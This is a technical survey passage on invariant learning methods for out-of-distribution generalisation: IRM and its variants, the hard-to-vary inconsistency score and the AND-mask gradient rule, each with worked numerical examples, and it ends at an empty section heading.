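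Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a version of Colored MNIST with this problem, using the class proportions just described in the two training environments. Images with label 1 are mostly green in one and mostly blue in the other, while images with label 0 are mostly red in both, so colour indicates both the label and the environment. In the test environment, most images with label 1 are red. The parameter $\rho$ is the probability that an image has its usual colour. IRM's accuracy fell sharply once $\rho$ exceeded about 0.75, where the shortcuts become more predictive than the digit's shape.

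Their remedy is to add a second penalty that makes the features of each class have the same distribution in every environment. A representation that encodes the environment violates this condition. Because the matching is done class by class, it does not force the network to discard "cow shape" when the proportion of cows changes, as ordinary feature matching does. The version below enforces this in the same way as DANN, except that the second classifier also receives the class. The figures are test accuracies:

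| Method | $\rho = 0.8$ | $\rho = 0.85$ | $\rho = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.2% | 27.8% | 24.6% |
| IRM | 58.0% | 50.6% | 49.3% |
| Class-wise matching alone | 30.4% | 29.5% | 25.5% |
| IRM with class-wise matching | 70.2% | 63.9% | 49.3% |
| Greyscale images | 73.1% | 73.5% | 73.6% |

The combination helped considerably at the two lower settings but not at all at the highest. Weighting both classes equally within each environment did not solve the problem either. The chest X-rays studied by Compton and colleagues have a similar structure, since disease rates differ between hospitals and artefacts identify the hospital, so IRM might leave that shortcut in place.

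### A predictor that passes IRMv1 but not full IRM

In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, $X_1$ for shape and $X_2$ for colour. The label $Y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each bit equals $Y$ except when its sign is flipped. $X_1$ flips with the same probability $\alpha$ in every environment, while $X_2$ flips with a probability $\beta$ that depends on the environment.

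With the original settings, $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta$ of 0.1 and 0.2, IRMv1 finds the right predictor when the penalty weight is very large. Kamath and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1 and $\beta$ to 0.2 and 0.25, which makes shape the better predictor in both environments. With squared loss, the best invariant predictor is then $0.8X_1$, but another predictor also has zero penalty and has a lower training loss. It returns 0.956 times the common value of $X_1$ and $X_2$ when they agree, and $0.294X_1$ when they disagree.

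The following table compares its output with the average label, in the cases where $X_1 = 1$:

| | $X_2 = 1$ | $X_2 = -1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor's output | 0.956 | 0.294 |
| Average label at $\beta = 0.2$ | 0.946 | 0.385 |
| Average label at $\beta = 0.25$ | 0.929 | 0.500 |

Full IRM excludes this predictor because the average label for a given output differs between the environments. IRMv1 does not detect the difference because rescaling the whole output would not lower the loss in any environment. The output is slightly too high when the features agree and too low when they disagree, and the two errors cancel within each environment.

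In a test environment with $\beta = 0.9$, half the mean squared error is 0.18 for the invariant predictor, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for the predictor that IRMv1 selects, so the penalty has made the model rely on colour more than ERM does. Adding environments does not help if $\beta$ is below 0.28 in all of them, because the same false solution has zero penalty in each. The penalty harms the model's confidence but not its decisions, because all three predictors have the same sign as $X_1$ and are therefore right 90% of the time.

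Kamath and colleagues also trained neural networks on coloured digits with these settings. IRMv1 lost its usual advantage over ERM, and the two had about the same test loss. IRMv1 did worse than ERM when the network processed shape and colour separately, which is closer to the two-bit model.

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, attribute the failure to IRMv1 imposing fewer conditions than full IRM. For squared loss, full IRM requires the average label to equal the output $o$ at every value of $o$, while IRMv1 requires only $\mathbb{E}[oY] = \mathbb{E}[o^2]$ in each environment. Both sides of this equation can change between environments, so it no longer forces anything to be constant across them.

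They propose to make $\mathbb{E}[oY]$ equal in all environments. In the two-bit example, this expectation is 0.70 in one environment and 0.67 in the other for the false solution, but 0.64 in both for $0.8X_1$. For linear problems, they prove that this condition removes every spurious feature if there are more environments than spurious features, again apart from degenerate cases. But the proof assumes that the label and the invariant features vary together in the same way in every environment. In the three-variable regression from the previous section, $\mathbb{E}[X_1Y]$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so the condition would exclude the right answer.

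### Conditions for reaching the worst-case optimum

If researchers could solve the original two-level problem exactly, would the result have the lowest possible worst-case risk? Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved that it would under certain conditions. They split the input into two parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and let $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contain every distribution in which $Y$ depends on $x_1$ in one fixed way. The relation of $x_2$ to the label can change without limit. For squared loss, the theorem has four conditions:

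- Every continuous representation that is invariant across the training environments is also invariant across $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$.
- The training environments together cover all possible values of $x_1$.
- The representation has more dimensions than $x_1$.
- The probability density of $Y$ given $x_1$ is continuous.

For cross-entropy, the last condition changes, and at least two labels must be possible at every value of $x_1$.

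The first of the proof's two main steps is to show that no predictor has a lower worst-case risk than the average of $Y$ given $x_1$. This holds because, for any environment, $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contains another with the same $x_1$ and $Y$ in which $x_2$ is pure noise and so cannot improve a prediction.

Second, any representation that is invariant across $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ depends only on $x_1$. If it also changed with $x_2$, one could construct an environment in which a certain feature value always goes with a certain group of labels, and another in which it never does. Both would belong to $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$, so the representation would not be invariant. IRM is therefore restricted to functions of $x_1$, and the average of $Y$ given $x_1$ has the lowest training risk of these.

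Most of the difficulty lies in the first condition. It fails in the example with too few environments, where the sum of two spurious features is invariant across the training environments but not outside them. Toyota and Fukumizu do not establish which training environments are enough to satisfy the condition in their general setting, or consider whether IRMv1 finds the solution.

Kamath and colleagues give a partial answer for a narrower setting, where the environments form a family controlled by a few numbers, such as $\beta$. If inputs and labels take finitely many values and the probabilities vary smoothly enough (as analytic functions of those numbers), almost any two environments are enough to identify all the invariances that full IRM needs. Continuity alone is not enough, because the relation can stay constant over a whole range of training environments and change just beyond it.

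Even when the training environments are enough to identify every invariance, IRM can select the wrong one. Kamath and colleagues constructed a case in which the average label is $0.3X_1$ given $X_1$ alone and $0.3X_2$ given $X_2$ alone, in every environment. Each feature is invariant by itself, but the two together are not, so IRM can use only one. With $X_1$, the loss (half the mean squared error) is 0.47 in every environment. With $X_2$, it is below 0.47 in the training environments but rises almost to 0.50 in others, where $X_2$ is nearly always 0 and carries little information. IRM selects $X_2$ because its training loss is lower.

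This does not contradict Toyota and Fukumizu's theorem, because their $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ also contains environments in which the relation between $X_2$ and the label breaks down, so $X_2$ would not count as invariant. The failure comes from the invariance principle itself, which offers no better criterion than training loss for choosing between two invariant predictors.

### When the invariant features are not enough

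Another objection is that invariance can reduce accuracy too much. In *Balancing Robustness and Fairness via Partial Invariance*, Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2021) propose dividing the environments into groups and requiring invariance only within each group. *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance* (2023) develops this into a method called P-IRM and studies when the division improves on IRM.

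Suppose $Y = X_1 + cX_2$ plus noise, where $X_1$, $X_2$ and the noise each have variance 1, and $c$ is 1 in one country's hospitals and −1 in another's. Requiring invariance across all hospitals discards $X_2$ and leaves a mean squared error of 2. Requiring invariance only within each country keeps $X_2$ and reduces the error to 1, but it can still remove a feature whose relation to the label changes between hospitals in the same country.

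Using P-IRM on a new environment requires knowing its group. In the example, applying the wrong country's model gives an error of 5, which is worse than ignoring $X_2$. Splitting the environments into groups also leaves fewer in each, so by the argument of Rosenfeld and colleagues, each group's model can retain more shortcuts. Partial invariance therefore suits sources with a known structure, such as hospitals within countries, better than a new source that cannot be matched to a known group.

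### Small samples and similar environments

The invariance penalty can also fail because data are limited, since with finite samples almost no predictor is exactly invariant. Kamath and colleagues took three two-bit environments in which $\alpha$ is 0.25 and $\beta$ is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, then changed each of these numbers by at most 0.005, a typical error for samples of several thousand examples. After the change, the only predictor with zero penalty in all three environments was the one that always returns 0. At moderate penalty weights, IRMv1 gave nearly the same result as before, but as the weight increased it suddenly switched to the zero predictor. With real data, $\lambda$ should therefore grow only as fast as the sample size allows.

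Memorisation is again a problem in large networks, because it makes the penalty nearly vanish. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) proved in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* that if the total training loss is at most $\delta$, the squared gradient in the IRMv1 penalty is at most $2L\delta$ in every environment, where $L$ limits how quickly the gradient can change. This is because a non-negative loss that is close to zero can be very steep only if it curves sharply. The bound holds whichever features the model uses.

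Solving IRM exactly would not remove this weakness, which Yoshida and Slavakis attribute to IRMv1. A predictor with zero loss in every training environment is optimal in all of them, so it also satisfies IRM's original constraint. The loss may be low because limited data let the network memorise its examples, or because the training environments are so similar that a shortcut works almost perfectly in all of them.

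They demonstrated the effect of similarity in a regression with five invariant and five spurious features, where the environments differ in the scale of some of the noise. The first environment always had a scale of 0.2, and they moved the second closer to it. The table gives the mean squared error of the learned weights on the invariant features, for IRMv1 and for their best alternative, mm-IRMv1:

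| Scale in the second environment | IRMv1 | mm-IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 0.6 | 1.42 | 1.01 |

The alternative is much better at a scale of 1. At a scale of 0.6, its error is about 1, which is exactly the error that a model would have if it ignored the invariant features.

Yoshida and Slavakis borrow extrapolation from V-REx. They square the gradient for each example before averaging, which lets them combine the environments' penalties with negative weights. Their mm-IRMv1 penalises the worst such combination. A second version, v-IRMv1, adds the variance of the penalties across environments. On coloured digits, v-IRMv1 raised test accuracy from 64.7% to 68.1%. But on two image collections without an artificial shortcut, the changes were smaller than the variation between runs.

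The original penalty is zero for an invariant predictor because positive and negative gradients cancel when averaged. Squaring the gradients first prevents this. In the three-variable regression with normally distributed noise, the new penalty for $X_1$ is 400 in one environment and 1,600 in the other, compared with only 92 and 172 for the shortcut $X_2$. Both the worst-case version and the variance version would therefore favour the shortcut in this regression.

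### Using a few labels from the new environment

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, study linear regression when the learner also has a few labelled examples from the new environment, which makes the problem easier than domain generalisation. They use causal knowledge to list subsets of the inputs that might be invariant, and train one candidate model on the old data for each subset.

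In their main example, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are causes of $Y$, and $X_3$ and $X_4$ are effects of it. $Y$ equals $X_1 + X_2$ plus noise, and each effect equals $Y$ plus noise, all of variance 1. In the new environment, $X_1$, $X_2$ and the offset between $X_3$ and $Y$ all increase by $t$. The candidates then have these mean squared errors:

| Inputs used | Error in the new environment |
|---|---|
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 1 |
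| $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_4$ | 0.5 |
| All four | $0.33 + t^2/9$ |

Using only the causes is safe but discards useful information, because $X_4$ is also stable. The model with all four inputs is the best of the three until $t$ reaches about 1.2, and beyond that its error grows without limit.

Data from the old environments might not reveal any of this. Suppose they differ only in the mean of $X_1$. The regression on all four inputs is then the same in each environment, so IRM, V-REx and GroupDRO return it, as ERM does. Invariant causal prediction returns only $X_1$, and its error also grows without limit, because the change in $X_2$ shifts $Y$. Larger samples from the same environments would not correct this, because the fault lies in the choice of environments.

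A few labels from the new environment can show which candidate to use. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between two candidates' errors in that environment. Kostin and colleagues proved that about $1/\Delta$ labelled examples are enough to get the benefit of the better candidate, provided that it fits the new environment well and the old data are plentiful. They also proved that no algorithm can do so reliably with far fewer. In the example, choosing between the last two models takes about 40 times as many labels at $t = 1.3$ as at $t = 3$, so causal knowledge is most useful when the shift is large.

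The procedure first discards candidates that differ too much from a model trained only on the new labels. It then repeatedly averages the remaining candidates and drops those far from the average. Picking the candidate with the lowest error on the new examples can require about $1/\Delta^2$ examples. When $\Delta$ is 0.01, that is 10,000 instead of 100, ignoring constant factors. However large the shift, the procedure also needs a minimum number of labels that grows slightly faster than the number of inputs.

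In domain generalisation there are no such labels, so nobody can measure $\Delta$.

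## The hard-to-vary criterion as a measure of consistency

Without labels from the new environment, a learner can judge a model only by its behaviour in the training environments. IRM checks whether one classifier is optimal in all of them. Another test comes from the philosophy of science. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that good explanations are hard to vary, meaning that changing their details would spoil their account of the facts.

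His example of a bad explanation is the Greek myth of the seasons, in which winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter Persephone is in the underworld. Persephone must return every year because she ate pomegranate seeds there. Nothing about winter determines these details. The essay *The Effect of Good Explanations* points out that the story would work just as well if she had eaten figs or had to stay nine months instead of six.

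The modern explanation of the seasons is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the sun for half of its orbit. The details matter, because a different tilt would put the midday sun at the wrong height. Astronomers proposed the tilt to account for the sun's changing height over the year. It also explains, without modification, why the southern hemisphere has opposite seasons and why the tropics have none. Deutsch calls an explanation's ability to solve further problems its reach.

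Deutsch gives no formula for how hard an explanation is to vary. The LessWrong post *the worldview of david deutsch* calls his criterion a rather subjective form of Occam's razor, the preference for simple theories. But simplicity is not enough for Deutsch. "Everyone acts out of self-interest" is very simple, yet people can stretch it to fit any behaviour.

### Two chess books and a patchwork solution

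Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Explanations That Are Hard to Vary*, apply the criterion to neural networks. They imagine two second-hand books of chess puzzles, one with arrows on the diagrams that give away the answers and the other with handwritten solutions. A learner with both books can follow the arrows in one and read the handwriting in the other, or can learn to play chess. Either approach solves other puzzles from these two books, but only learning chess helps with a new one.

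Training on one book at a time would show the difference between the shortcuts and chess. A learner trained only on the book with arrows would not learn to read the handwriting in the other book, and vice versa, but could learn chess from either. Parascandolo and colleagues call solutions "patchwork" if they combine different strategies for different environments, and hypothesise that such solutions fail in new environments.

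They trace the problem partly to how training combines gradients. Suppose one parameter controls how much a network relies on arrows, and another how much it relies on handwriting. If the gradient is (1, 0) for the first book and (0, 1) for the second, the average is (0.5, 0.5), so the network learns both shortcuts. Averaging acts like a logical OR, because a pattern that helps in any environment affects the update. Multiplying gradient sizes is closer to a logical AND, because the product is large only if every factor is. The component-wise geometric mean of the two gradients is (0, 0).

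Averaging has the advantage of lowering the pooled loss quickly. But if shortcuts are easier to learn than chess, learning them can bring the loss close to zero first, leaving almost no gradient for learning chess.

### The inconsistency score

Parascandolo and colleagues measure how much of a patchwork a solution is by varying its parameters. Let $R^e(\theta)$ be the risk in environment $e$ of a network with parameters $\theta$, and let $\theta^*$ be the parameters to which training on the pooled data converges. The set $N^{\epsilon}_{e,\theta^*}$ contains every $\theta$ connected to $\theta^*$ by a continuous path along which the risk in $e$ stays within a small tolerance $\epsilon$ of $R^e(\theta^*)$. All of these parameters perform about as well as $\theta^*$ in environment $e$.

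The inconsistency score is the largest change that such variations can cause in another environment:

$$\mathcal{I}^{\epsilon}(\theta^*) = \max_{e,\,e'} \; \max_{\theta \in N^{\epsilon}_{e,\theta^*}} \left| R^{e'}(\theta) - R^{e}(\theta^*) \right|$$

The inner maximum is the largest gap between the original loss in $e$ and the loss in $e'$ over all the variations allowed in $e$. The outer maximum takes the worst pair of environments. Parascandolo and colleagues published this definition in 2021. Their 2020 preprint subtracts $R^e(\theta)$ instead of $R^e(\theta^*)$, which changes the result by at most $\epsilon$.

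A small network illustrates a high score. Its target is a staircase that rises from 0 to 1 just before $x = 0.5$ and from 1 to 2 between $x = 0.7$ and $x = 0.8$. Environment A contains the inputs below 0.5 and environment B the rest. The network has two hidden units, one for each step. Changing the height of the second step from 1 to −0.5 makes almost no difference in A, but in B it lowers the network's output above $x = 0.8$ from 2 to 0.5.

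Invariant learning consistency (ILC) extends the score from one solution to a training algorithm $\mathcal{A}$:

$$\text{ILC}(\mathcal{A}) = -\mathbb{E}_{\theta^0 \sim p}\big[\mathcal{I}^{\epsilon}(\mathcal{A}(\theta^0))\big]$$

Here, $\theta^0$ is a random starting point drawn from the distribution $p$, and $\mathcal{A}(\theta^0)$ is the solution that the algorithm reaches when it starts at $\theta^0$ and trains on the pooled data. Because of the minus sign, a higher ILC is better. Changing either the algorithm or the type of model can improve the ILC.

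### Curvature and the two kinds of mean

Near a minimum, the score depends on how the loss curves in each environment, which is described by the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Parascandolo and colleagues assume that $\theta^*$ is a minimum with zero loss in two environments, A and B, and that their Hessians $H_A$ and $H_B$ are diagonal. Each parameter then has its own curvature in each environment, and moving by $\delta$ from $\theta^*$ gives a loss of about $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top H_A \delta$ in A.

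The Hessian of the pooled loss is the arithmetic mean of the two. It can be large in a direction where only one environment has a strong curvature, so it behaves like a logical OR. The geometric mean is large only where both curvatures are. In one of the paper's examples, each environment is nearly flat in the direction where the other is steep:

| | First parameter | Second parameter | Determinant |
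|---|---|---|---|
| $H_A$ | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| $H_B$ | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.276 |
| Geometric mean | 0.224 | 0.224 | 0.05 |

Changing the first parameter until the loss in A reaches $\epsilon$ raises the loss in B to $20\epsilon$. The inconsistency is therefore $20\epsilon$ ($19\epsilon$ under the preprint's definition). Whenever the Hessians are diagonal and the loss at the minimum is zero, the inconsistency equals $\epsilon$ times the largest ratio between the two environments' curvatures in any direction.

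Parascandolo and colleagues also state an upper bound on the score. It uses $r$, the determinant of the arithmetic mean divided by the determinant of the geometric mean:

$$\mathcal{I}^{\epsilon}(\theta^*) \le 2r^2\epsilon$$

In the example, $r$ is about 5.5, so the bound is about $61\epsilon$, three times the true value.

The bound as stated is wrong, though. If both environments have a curvature of 1 for the second parameter, and the curvatures for the first remain 0.05 and 1, the inconsistency is still $20\epsilon$, but the formula gives $11\epsilon$. The steps of the paper's proof support a factor of 4 instead of 2, which gives $22\epsilon$ here and $122\epsilon$ in the original example.

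Even after this correction, the bound is of little use for a large network, because the determinants multiply small differences across all parameters. If one environment's loss is twice as curved as the other's in each of 100 directions, the inconsistency is only $2\epsilon$, while the corrected bound is about $520{,}000\epsilon$. The determinants illustrate the difference between the two means, but the largest curvature ratio is simpler and gives the inconsistency exactly.

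The practical proposal is to follow the geometric mean of the environments' gradients instead of their average. In the example, this slows the approach to $\theta^*$ to 43% of its usual speed, whereas two environments with identical curvature would cause no slowdown. The minimum does not move, so the slowdown helps only if the network reaches a more consistent solution in the meantime. The geometric mean also has no natural definition when gradients have opposite signs, which is one reason Parascandolo and colleagues replaced it in practice with the AND-mask, a rule based on sign agreement.

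### Unequal losses and noisy labels

Real environments rarely all have zero loss at the same point. Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2021), in *Fishr*, dropped this assumption while still requiring $\theta^*$ to be a minimum in every environment. If the loss is exactly quadratic around $\theta^*$ with positive curvature in every direction, then for small enough $\epsilon$:

$$\mathcal{I}^{\epsilon}(\theta^*) = \max_{(A,B)}\left(R^B(\theta^*) - R^A(\theta^*) + \max_{\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top H_A \delta \le \epsilon} \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H_B \delta\right)$$

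The first part is the difference between the environments' risks, which V-REx also penalises. The second part is the effect of curvature. Ramé and colleagues reduce both by making the variance of the gradients similar across environments, because gradient variances approximate the diagonal of the Hessian and take less computation.

Because the score includes the risk difference, it has the same weakness as V-REx when some environments have noisier labels than others. In the three-variable regression from the earlier sections, which neither paper discusses, the score strongly favours the shortcut $X_2$. The invariant predictor $X_1$ has risks of 10 and 20, so its inconsistency is at least 10. The ERM predictor, which relies mostly on $X_2$, has an inconsistency of only about 0.19 at a tolerance of 0.01.

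Parascandolo and colleagues accept a stricter notion of invariance than IRM's. They argue that a second country is unnecessary in the cow example. If grass appears in only 80% of the cow pictures from one country, it cannot be what makes a picture show a cow, because the cow should be in all of them. They recognise, however, that if some pictures labelled "cow" contain no cow, a learner that demands complete consistency might start to discard the features of cows as well.

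### What a low score leaves open

Deutsch's test changes the explanation and keeps the facts fixed, whereas invariance tests keep a relation fixed while the circumstances change. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) defends invariance as a criterion of truth, drawing on philosophers such as Robert Nozick and James Woodward. Woodward argues that a claim that a relation is invariant is incomplete until it specifies the changes under which the relation holds. The inconsistency score combines the two tests by varying the parameters and then comparing environments, but it covers only changes between the training environments.

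A low score therefore does not guarantee reach. If previous owners had written the answers in both chess books, reading the handwriting could be a perfectly consistent strategy but would still fail on a clean copy. Rosenfeld and colleagues found the same problem with IRM when there are too few environments. Deutsch would also reject the strategy because it does not explain why any of the moves are good.

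The score also does not penalise useless details. A network parameter that has no effect on the loss in any environment can be changed freely, like the fruit in the Persephone myth, but it does not raise the score. A detail raises the score when it matters in some environments and not in others.

This can count against a correct model. Suppose the true law is $y = x_1 + x_2$, and $x_2$ is zero throughout environment A but varies in B. A model with the right weights, (1, 1), fits both environments perfectly. But the data in A do not constrain the second weight, and changing it can make the loss in B arbitrarily large, so the correct model's inconsistency is infinite. Parascandolo and colleagues mention the general case where one environment is flat in a direction and another is curved, and treat it as the highest possible inconsistency. They do not point out that a correct model can have infinite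 inconsistency simply because one environment lacks some of the relevant data.

Such directions are probably common in neural networks. Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026), in *Flat oceans*, searched for parameter changes that leave a network's outputs on a given dataset unchanged. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 128 units on images of handwritten digits and examined the outputs on 10,000 of the training images. At high training accuracy, the changes to the second or third layer alone that preserved these outputs spanned 16–64% of that layer's dimensions. They treated the slope of each unit's response as fixed, so the result holds in the real network only up to a certain distance. In a smaller network, the typical distance was about 300 times as large as in random directions.

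Lanzillotta and Hofmann did not divide their images into environments. But if the data from each source leave a similar amount of freedom, some changes that are harmless for one source are likely to be harmful for another. A high score could then reflect the limited variety of each source's data as much as a patchwork solution.

### The same predictions with different scores

Any continuous, invertible change of parameters, such as a change of units, leaves the score the same, because its definition uses only losses and connected paths, not distances. But the score does depend on which parameters a model has.

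For example, let the true law be $y = 2x$, with inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1 in environment A and from 1 to 2 in environment B. A model with a single slope, $y = wx$, has an inconsistency of $7\epsilon$ at $w = 2$, because the average of $x^2$ is seven times as large in B as in A. A second model uses one slope below $x = 1$ and another above it. If both slopes are 2, it makes the same predictions as the first model, but its inconsistency is infinite because the data in A do not constrain the upper slope.

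This difference fits Deutsch's criterion rather well, since the model with two slopes leaves free a detail that the other model fixes. But the two models are equally accurate in every possible environment, so the score cannot directly measure out-of-distribution performance. At best, it indicates whether a way of building and training models tends to produce solutions that generalise.

The geometric mean of the gradients is more fragile than the score, because it also depends on the choice of coordinates. In the example with curvatures of 0.05 and 1, at a point that is a distance of 1 from the minimum in both parameters, the environments' gradients are (0.05, 1) and (1, 0.05), and their geometric mean is (0.224, 0.224). If the coordinates are instead the sum and the difference of the two parameters, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$, both environments have a gradient of 0.742 for the sum. Their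 gradients for the difference are opposite, so they cancel in the average and count as zero in the geometric mean. Converted back to the original parameters, the gradient used for the update is (0.525, 0.525), which is the ordinary average, so the slowdown disappears.

Other measures of consistency do not vary the parameters. *A robust assessment for invariant representations* (2024) compares the average label for given features between environments, which IRM aims to make equal. *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (2026) measures how much a model's internal features vary between problems with the same logical structure but different subject areas. The second measure depends on the scale of the features. Halving them all would cut it to a quarter, even if doubling the next layer's weights kept the predictions the same.

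### Hard to vary and flat minima

A common view in machine learning is that flat minima generalise well. Small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss at a flat minimum but raise it quickly at a sharp one. Taken literally, "hard to vary" therefore seems to favour sharp minima.

The inconsistency score favours neither sharp nor flat minima. In the quadratic case, multiplying the curvature of every environment by 100 makes a minimum much sharper but does not change the score, because the ratios between environments stay the same. Two minima can also be equally flat in the pooled loss and have very different scores. If both environments had a curvature of 0.525 in each direction, the pooled loss would be the same as in the example above, but the inconsistency would be $\epsilon$ instead of $20\epsilon$.

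Flatness is also compatible with Deutsch's idea if one counts only the details that affect a model's predictions. A parameter that can take a wide range of values without changing the predictions adds little to the explanation. A flat minimum is then a solution with few precise details, which is close to the simplicity that the LessWrong post finds in Deutsch. Consistency is a separate requirement that the same details matter in every environment.

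Unlike the score, measures of flatness can change even when a network's predictions do not. In a network with ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and return zero for negative ones, doubling the weights and biases of one layer and halving the weights of the next changes the curvature but not the predictions or the inconsistency. Measures that use a fixed distance in parameter space have the same problem. For example, *Inconsistency-Aware Minimization* (2026) defines local inconsistency as the largest expected change in a model's outputs within a given radius of its parameters. Despite the name, this is a form of sharpness and does not compare environments.

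The evidence on flatness mostly concerns test data from the same distribution as the training data. *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training* (2023) compared several predictors of the gap between training and test loss. The difference in outputs between models trained on the same data by the same random procedure predicted the gap better than sharpness did. This difference is yet another meaning of "inconsistency". The measure had a slight advantage because it used additional unlabelled data, but it also did better than sharpness measured on additional labelled data.

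In a small but direct comparison on Colored MNIST, Ramé and colleagues found that ERM reached flatter minima than their method but did not generalise better under distribution shift. The difference between the two environments' Hessians kept growing during ERM training, whereas under their penalty the Hessians became similar in size and direction. This supports consistency over flatness as a guide to out-of-distribution performance. But the penalty also equalises the environments' risks, and V-REx shows that this alone can improve results on this dataset, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of curvature.

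## Masking gradient components on which data sources disagree

The consistency score evaluates a model only after training. To influence training, Parascandolo and colleagues proposed the AND-mask, which changes a parameter only if its gradient has the same sign in enough environments. The loss function stays the same, and the mask changes only the gradient passed to the optimiser.

### The AND-mask step by step

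Suppose a batch contains data from $d$ environments, and choose a threshold $\tau$ between 0 and 1. One training step then has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss in each environment separately.
2. For each parameter, count +1 for every environment with a positive gradient and −1 for every environment with a negative one, and add these up.
3. Keep the parameter if the absolute value of this sum is at least $\tau d$.
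4. Average the gradients over the environments, set the average to zero for every parameter that failed, and pass the result to the optimiser.

As a formula, the mask for parameter $j$ is

$$[m_\tau]_j = \mathbb{1}\left[\tau d \le \left|\sum_{e} \operatorname{sign}\big([\nabla R^e(\theta)]_j\big)\right|\right]$$

which equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If no gradient is exactly zero, a parameter passes when at least $d(\tau+1)/2$ environments have the same sign. A threshold of 0 gives ordinary training, and a threshold of 1 requires all the environments to agree.

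With five environments, the signs can split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2. These splits correspond to thresholds of 1, 0.6 and 0.2, as Vera, González and Rey Vega (2023) point out in *Invariant Representations in Deep Learning for Optoacoustic Imaging*. At a threshold of 0.6, four signs must agree. Here is the result for three parameters:

| Gradients in the five environments | Sum of signs | Average gradient | Masked gradient |
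|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.7 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, −2.0 | 3 | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| 3.0, 2.0, 1.0, −0.1, −0.1 | 1 | 1.16 | 0 |

The third parameter has the largest average gradient but fails because the signs split 3–2. The second passes with four positive signs, yet its average is negative because the fifth environment's gradient outweighs the other four. The update therefore moves this parameter in the direction that helps one environment and harms the other four. This cannot happen at a threshold of 1, which requires all five signs to agree.

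### Why signs replace the geometric mean

Besides its problem with opposite signs, the geometric mean stops a parameter from changing when one environment's gradient is zero, and it requires logarithms for numerical stability, which makes it slower to compute. Popular optimisers such as Adam also rescale each gradient component, which removes most of the difference between the geometric and arithmetic means except where the geometric mean is zero. Parascandolo and colleagues therefore kept the arithmetic mean and used the gradients' signs to decide which components to set to zero.

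Because of this simplification, the AND-mask detects gradients with opposite signs but ignores differences in their magnitude. In the earlier example, two environments share a minimum but have curvatures of 0.05 and 1. Their gradients always have the same sign for each parameter, so the mask never changes anything, although the inconsistency score is $20\epsilon$.

### Two propositions

Parascandolo and colleagues proved that masked gradient descent converges in a limited sense. If the gradient of the pooled loss changes at a rate of at most $L$, the learning rate $\eta$ is at most $1/L$, and the loss starts at $R_0$ and is never negative, then the squared length of the masked gradient is at most $2R_0/(\eta k)$ at least once within $k$ steps on the full data. This does not guarantee a low loss, because the masked gradient can be small either when the loss is nearly flat or when the environments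 disagree about every parameter.

Their other proposition is about random gradients. Suppose each of $n$ parameters has an independent, normally distributed gradient with mean 0 and variance 1 in each of $d$ environments. The average gradient then has expected squared length $n/d$. If the required share of matching signs is fixed above one half, the mask reduces this to at most the order of $n/c^d$, for some $1 < c \le 2$. The expected squared length therefore falls exponentially with the number of environments under the mask, but only as $1/d$ under averaging alone.

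If the mask requires the gradient signs to agree across all $d$ environments, a component with random signs passes the mask with probability $2 \times (1/2)^d$. This is 1/8 for four environments and 1/512 for ten. With five environments, lowering the agreement threshold from 1 to 0.6 raises the probability from 1/16 to 3/8.

The same strictness slows the learning of real patterns when the gradients are noisy. If a shared pattern produces the right sign in each of ten environments 80% of the time, all ten signs agree in only about 11% of steps. That is still about 55 times as often as for a random component, so the mask strongly favours shared patterns, but it also discards most of their updates. In several experiments, Parascandolo and colleagues compensated by scaling up the surviving components in each layer.

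### Spirals with shortcuts

To test whether the mask can find a difficult invariant pattern, Parascandolo and colleagues built a two-class problem with 34 input numbers. Two give the position of a point on one of two interlocking spirals, and each spiral has the same label in every environment. The other 32 form a shortcut. They contain a random vector specific to the environment, which appears unchanged for one label and with its signs reversed for the other.

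The training data has 32 environments with 1,280 examples each. A flat boundary in the shortcut dimensions separates the two labels perfectly in all of them, so a network can fit the training data without learning the spirals. In the test data, the shortcut values are random and only the spirals help predict the label.

Ordinary networks with standard regularisation, such as dropout and penalties on large weights, did no better than chance on the test data. Neither did DANN, which can make the environments indistinguishable while using only shortcut features. Only the AND-mask reached perfect test accuracy; other methods, including IRM, fell short. Its best setting required full agreement and included a penalty on large weights. Without the mask, networks began to learn the spirals only once there were 1,024 environments.

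The researchers also checked that the mask selects the right part of the gradient. They shuffled either the spiral inputs or the shortcut inputs across examples, which isolates the gradient due to the other. In an untrained network, the shortcut gradient dominated the average. As they raised the agreement threshold, the remaining components carried less of the shortcut gradient, and when the threshold required nearly full agreement, most of them reflected the spirals. A reversed mask that kept only the conflicting components had the opposite effect.

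One weakness is that the search for good settings used test results. The researchers stopped any run whose training accuracy exceeded 97% while its test accuracy was below 60%. This rule removes the runs that rely on the shortcut, but applying it requires data from new environments.

### Random and noisy labels

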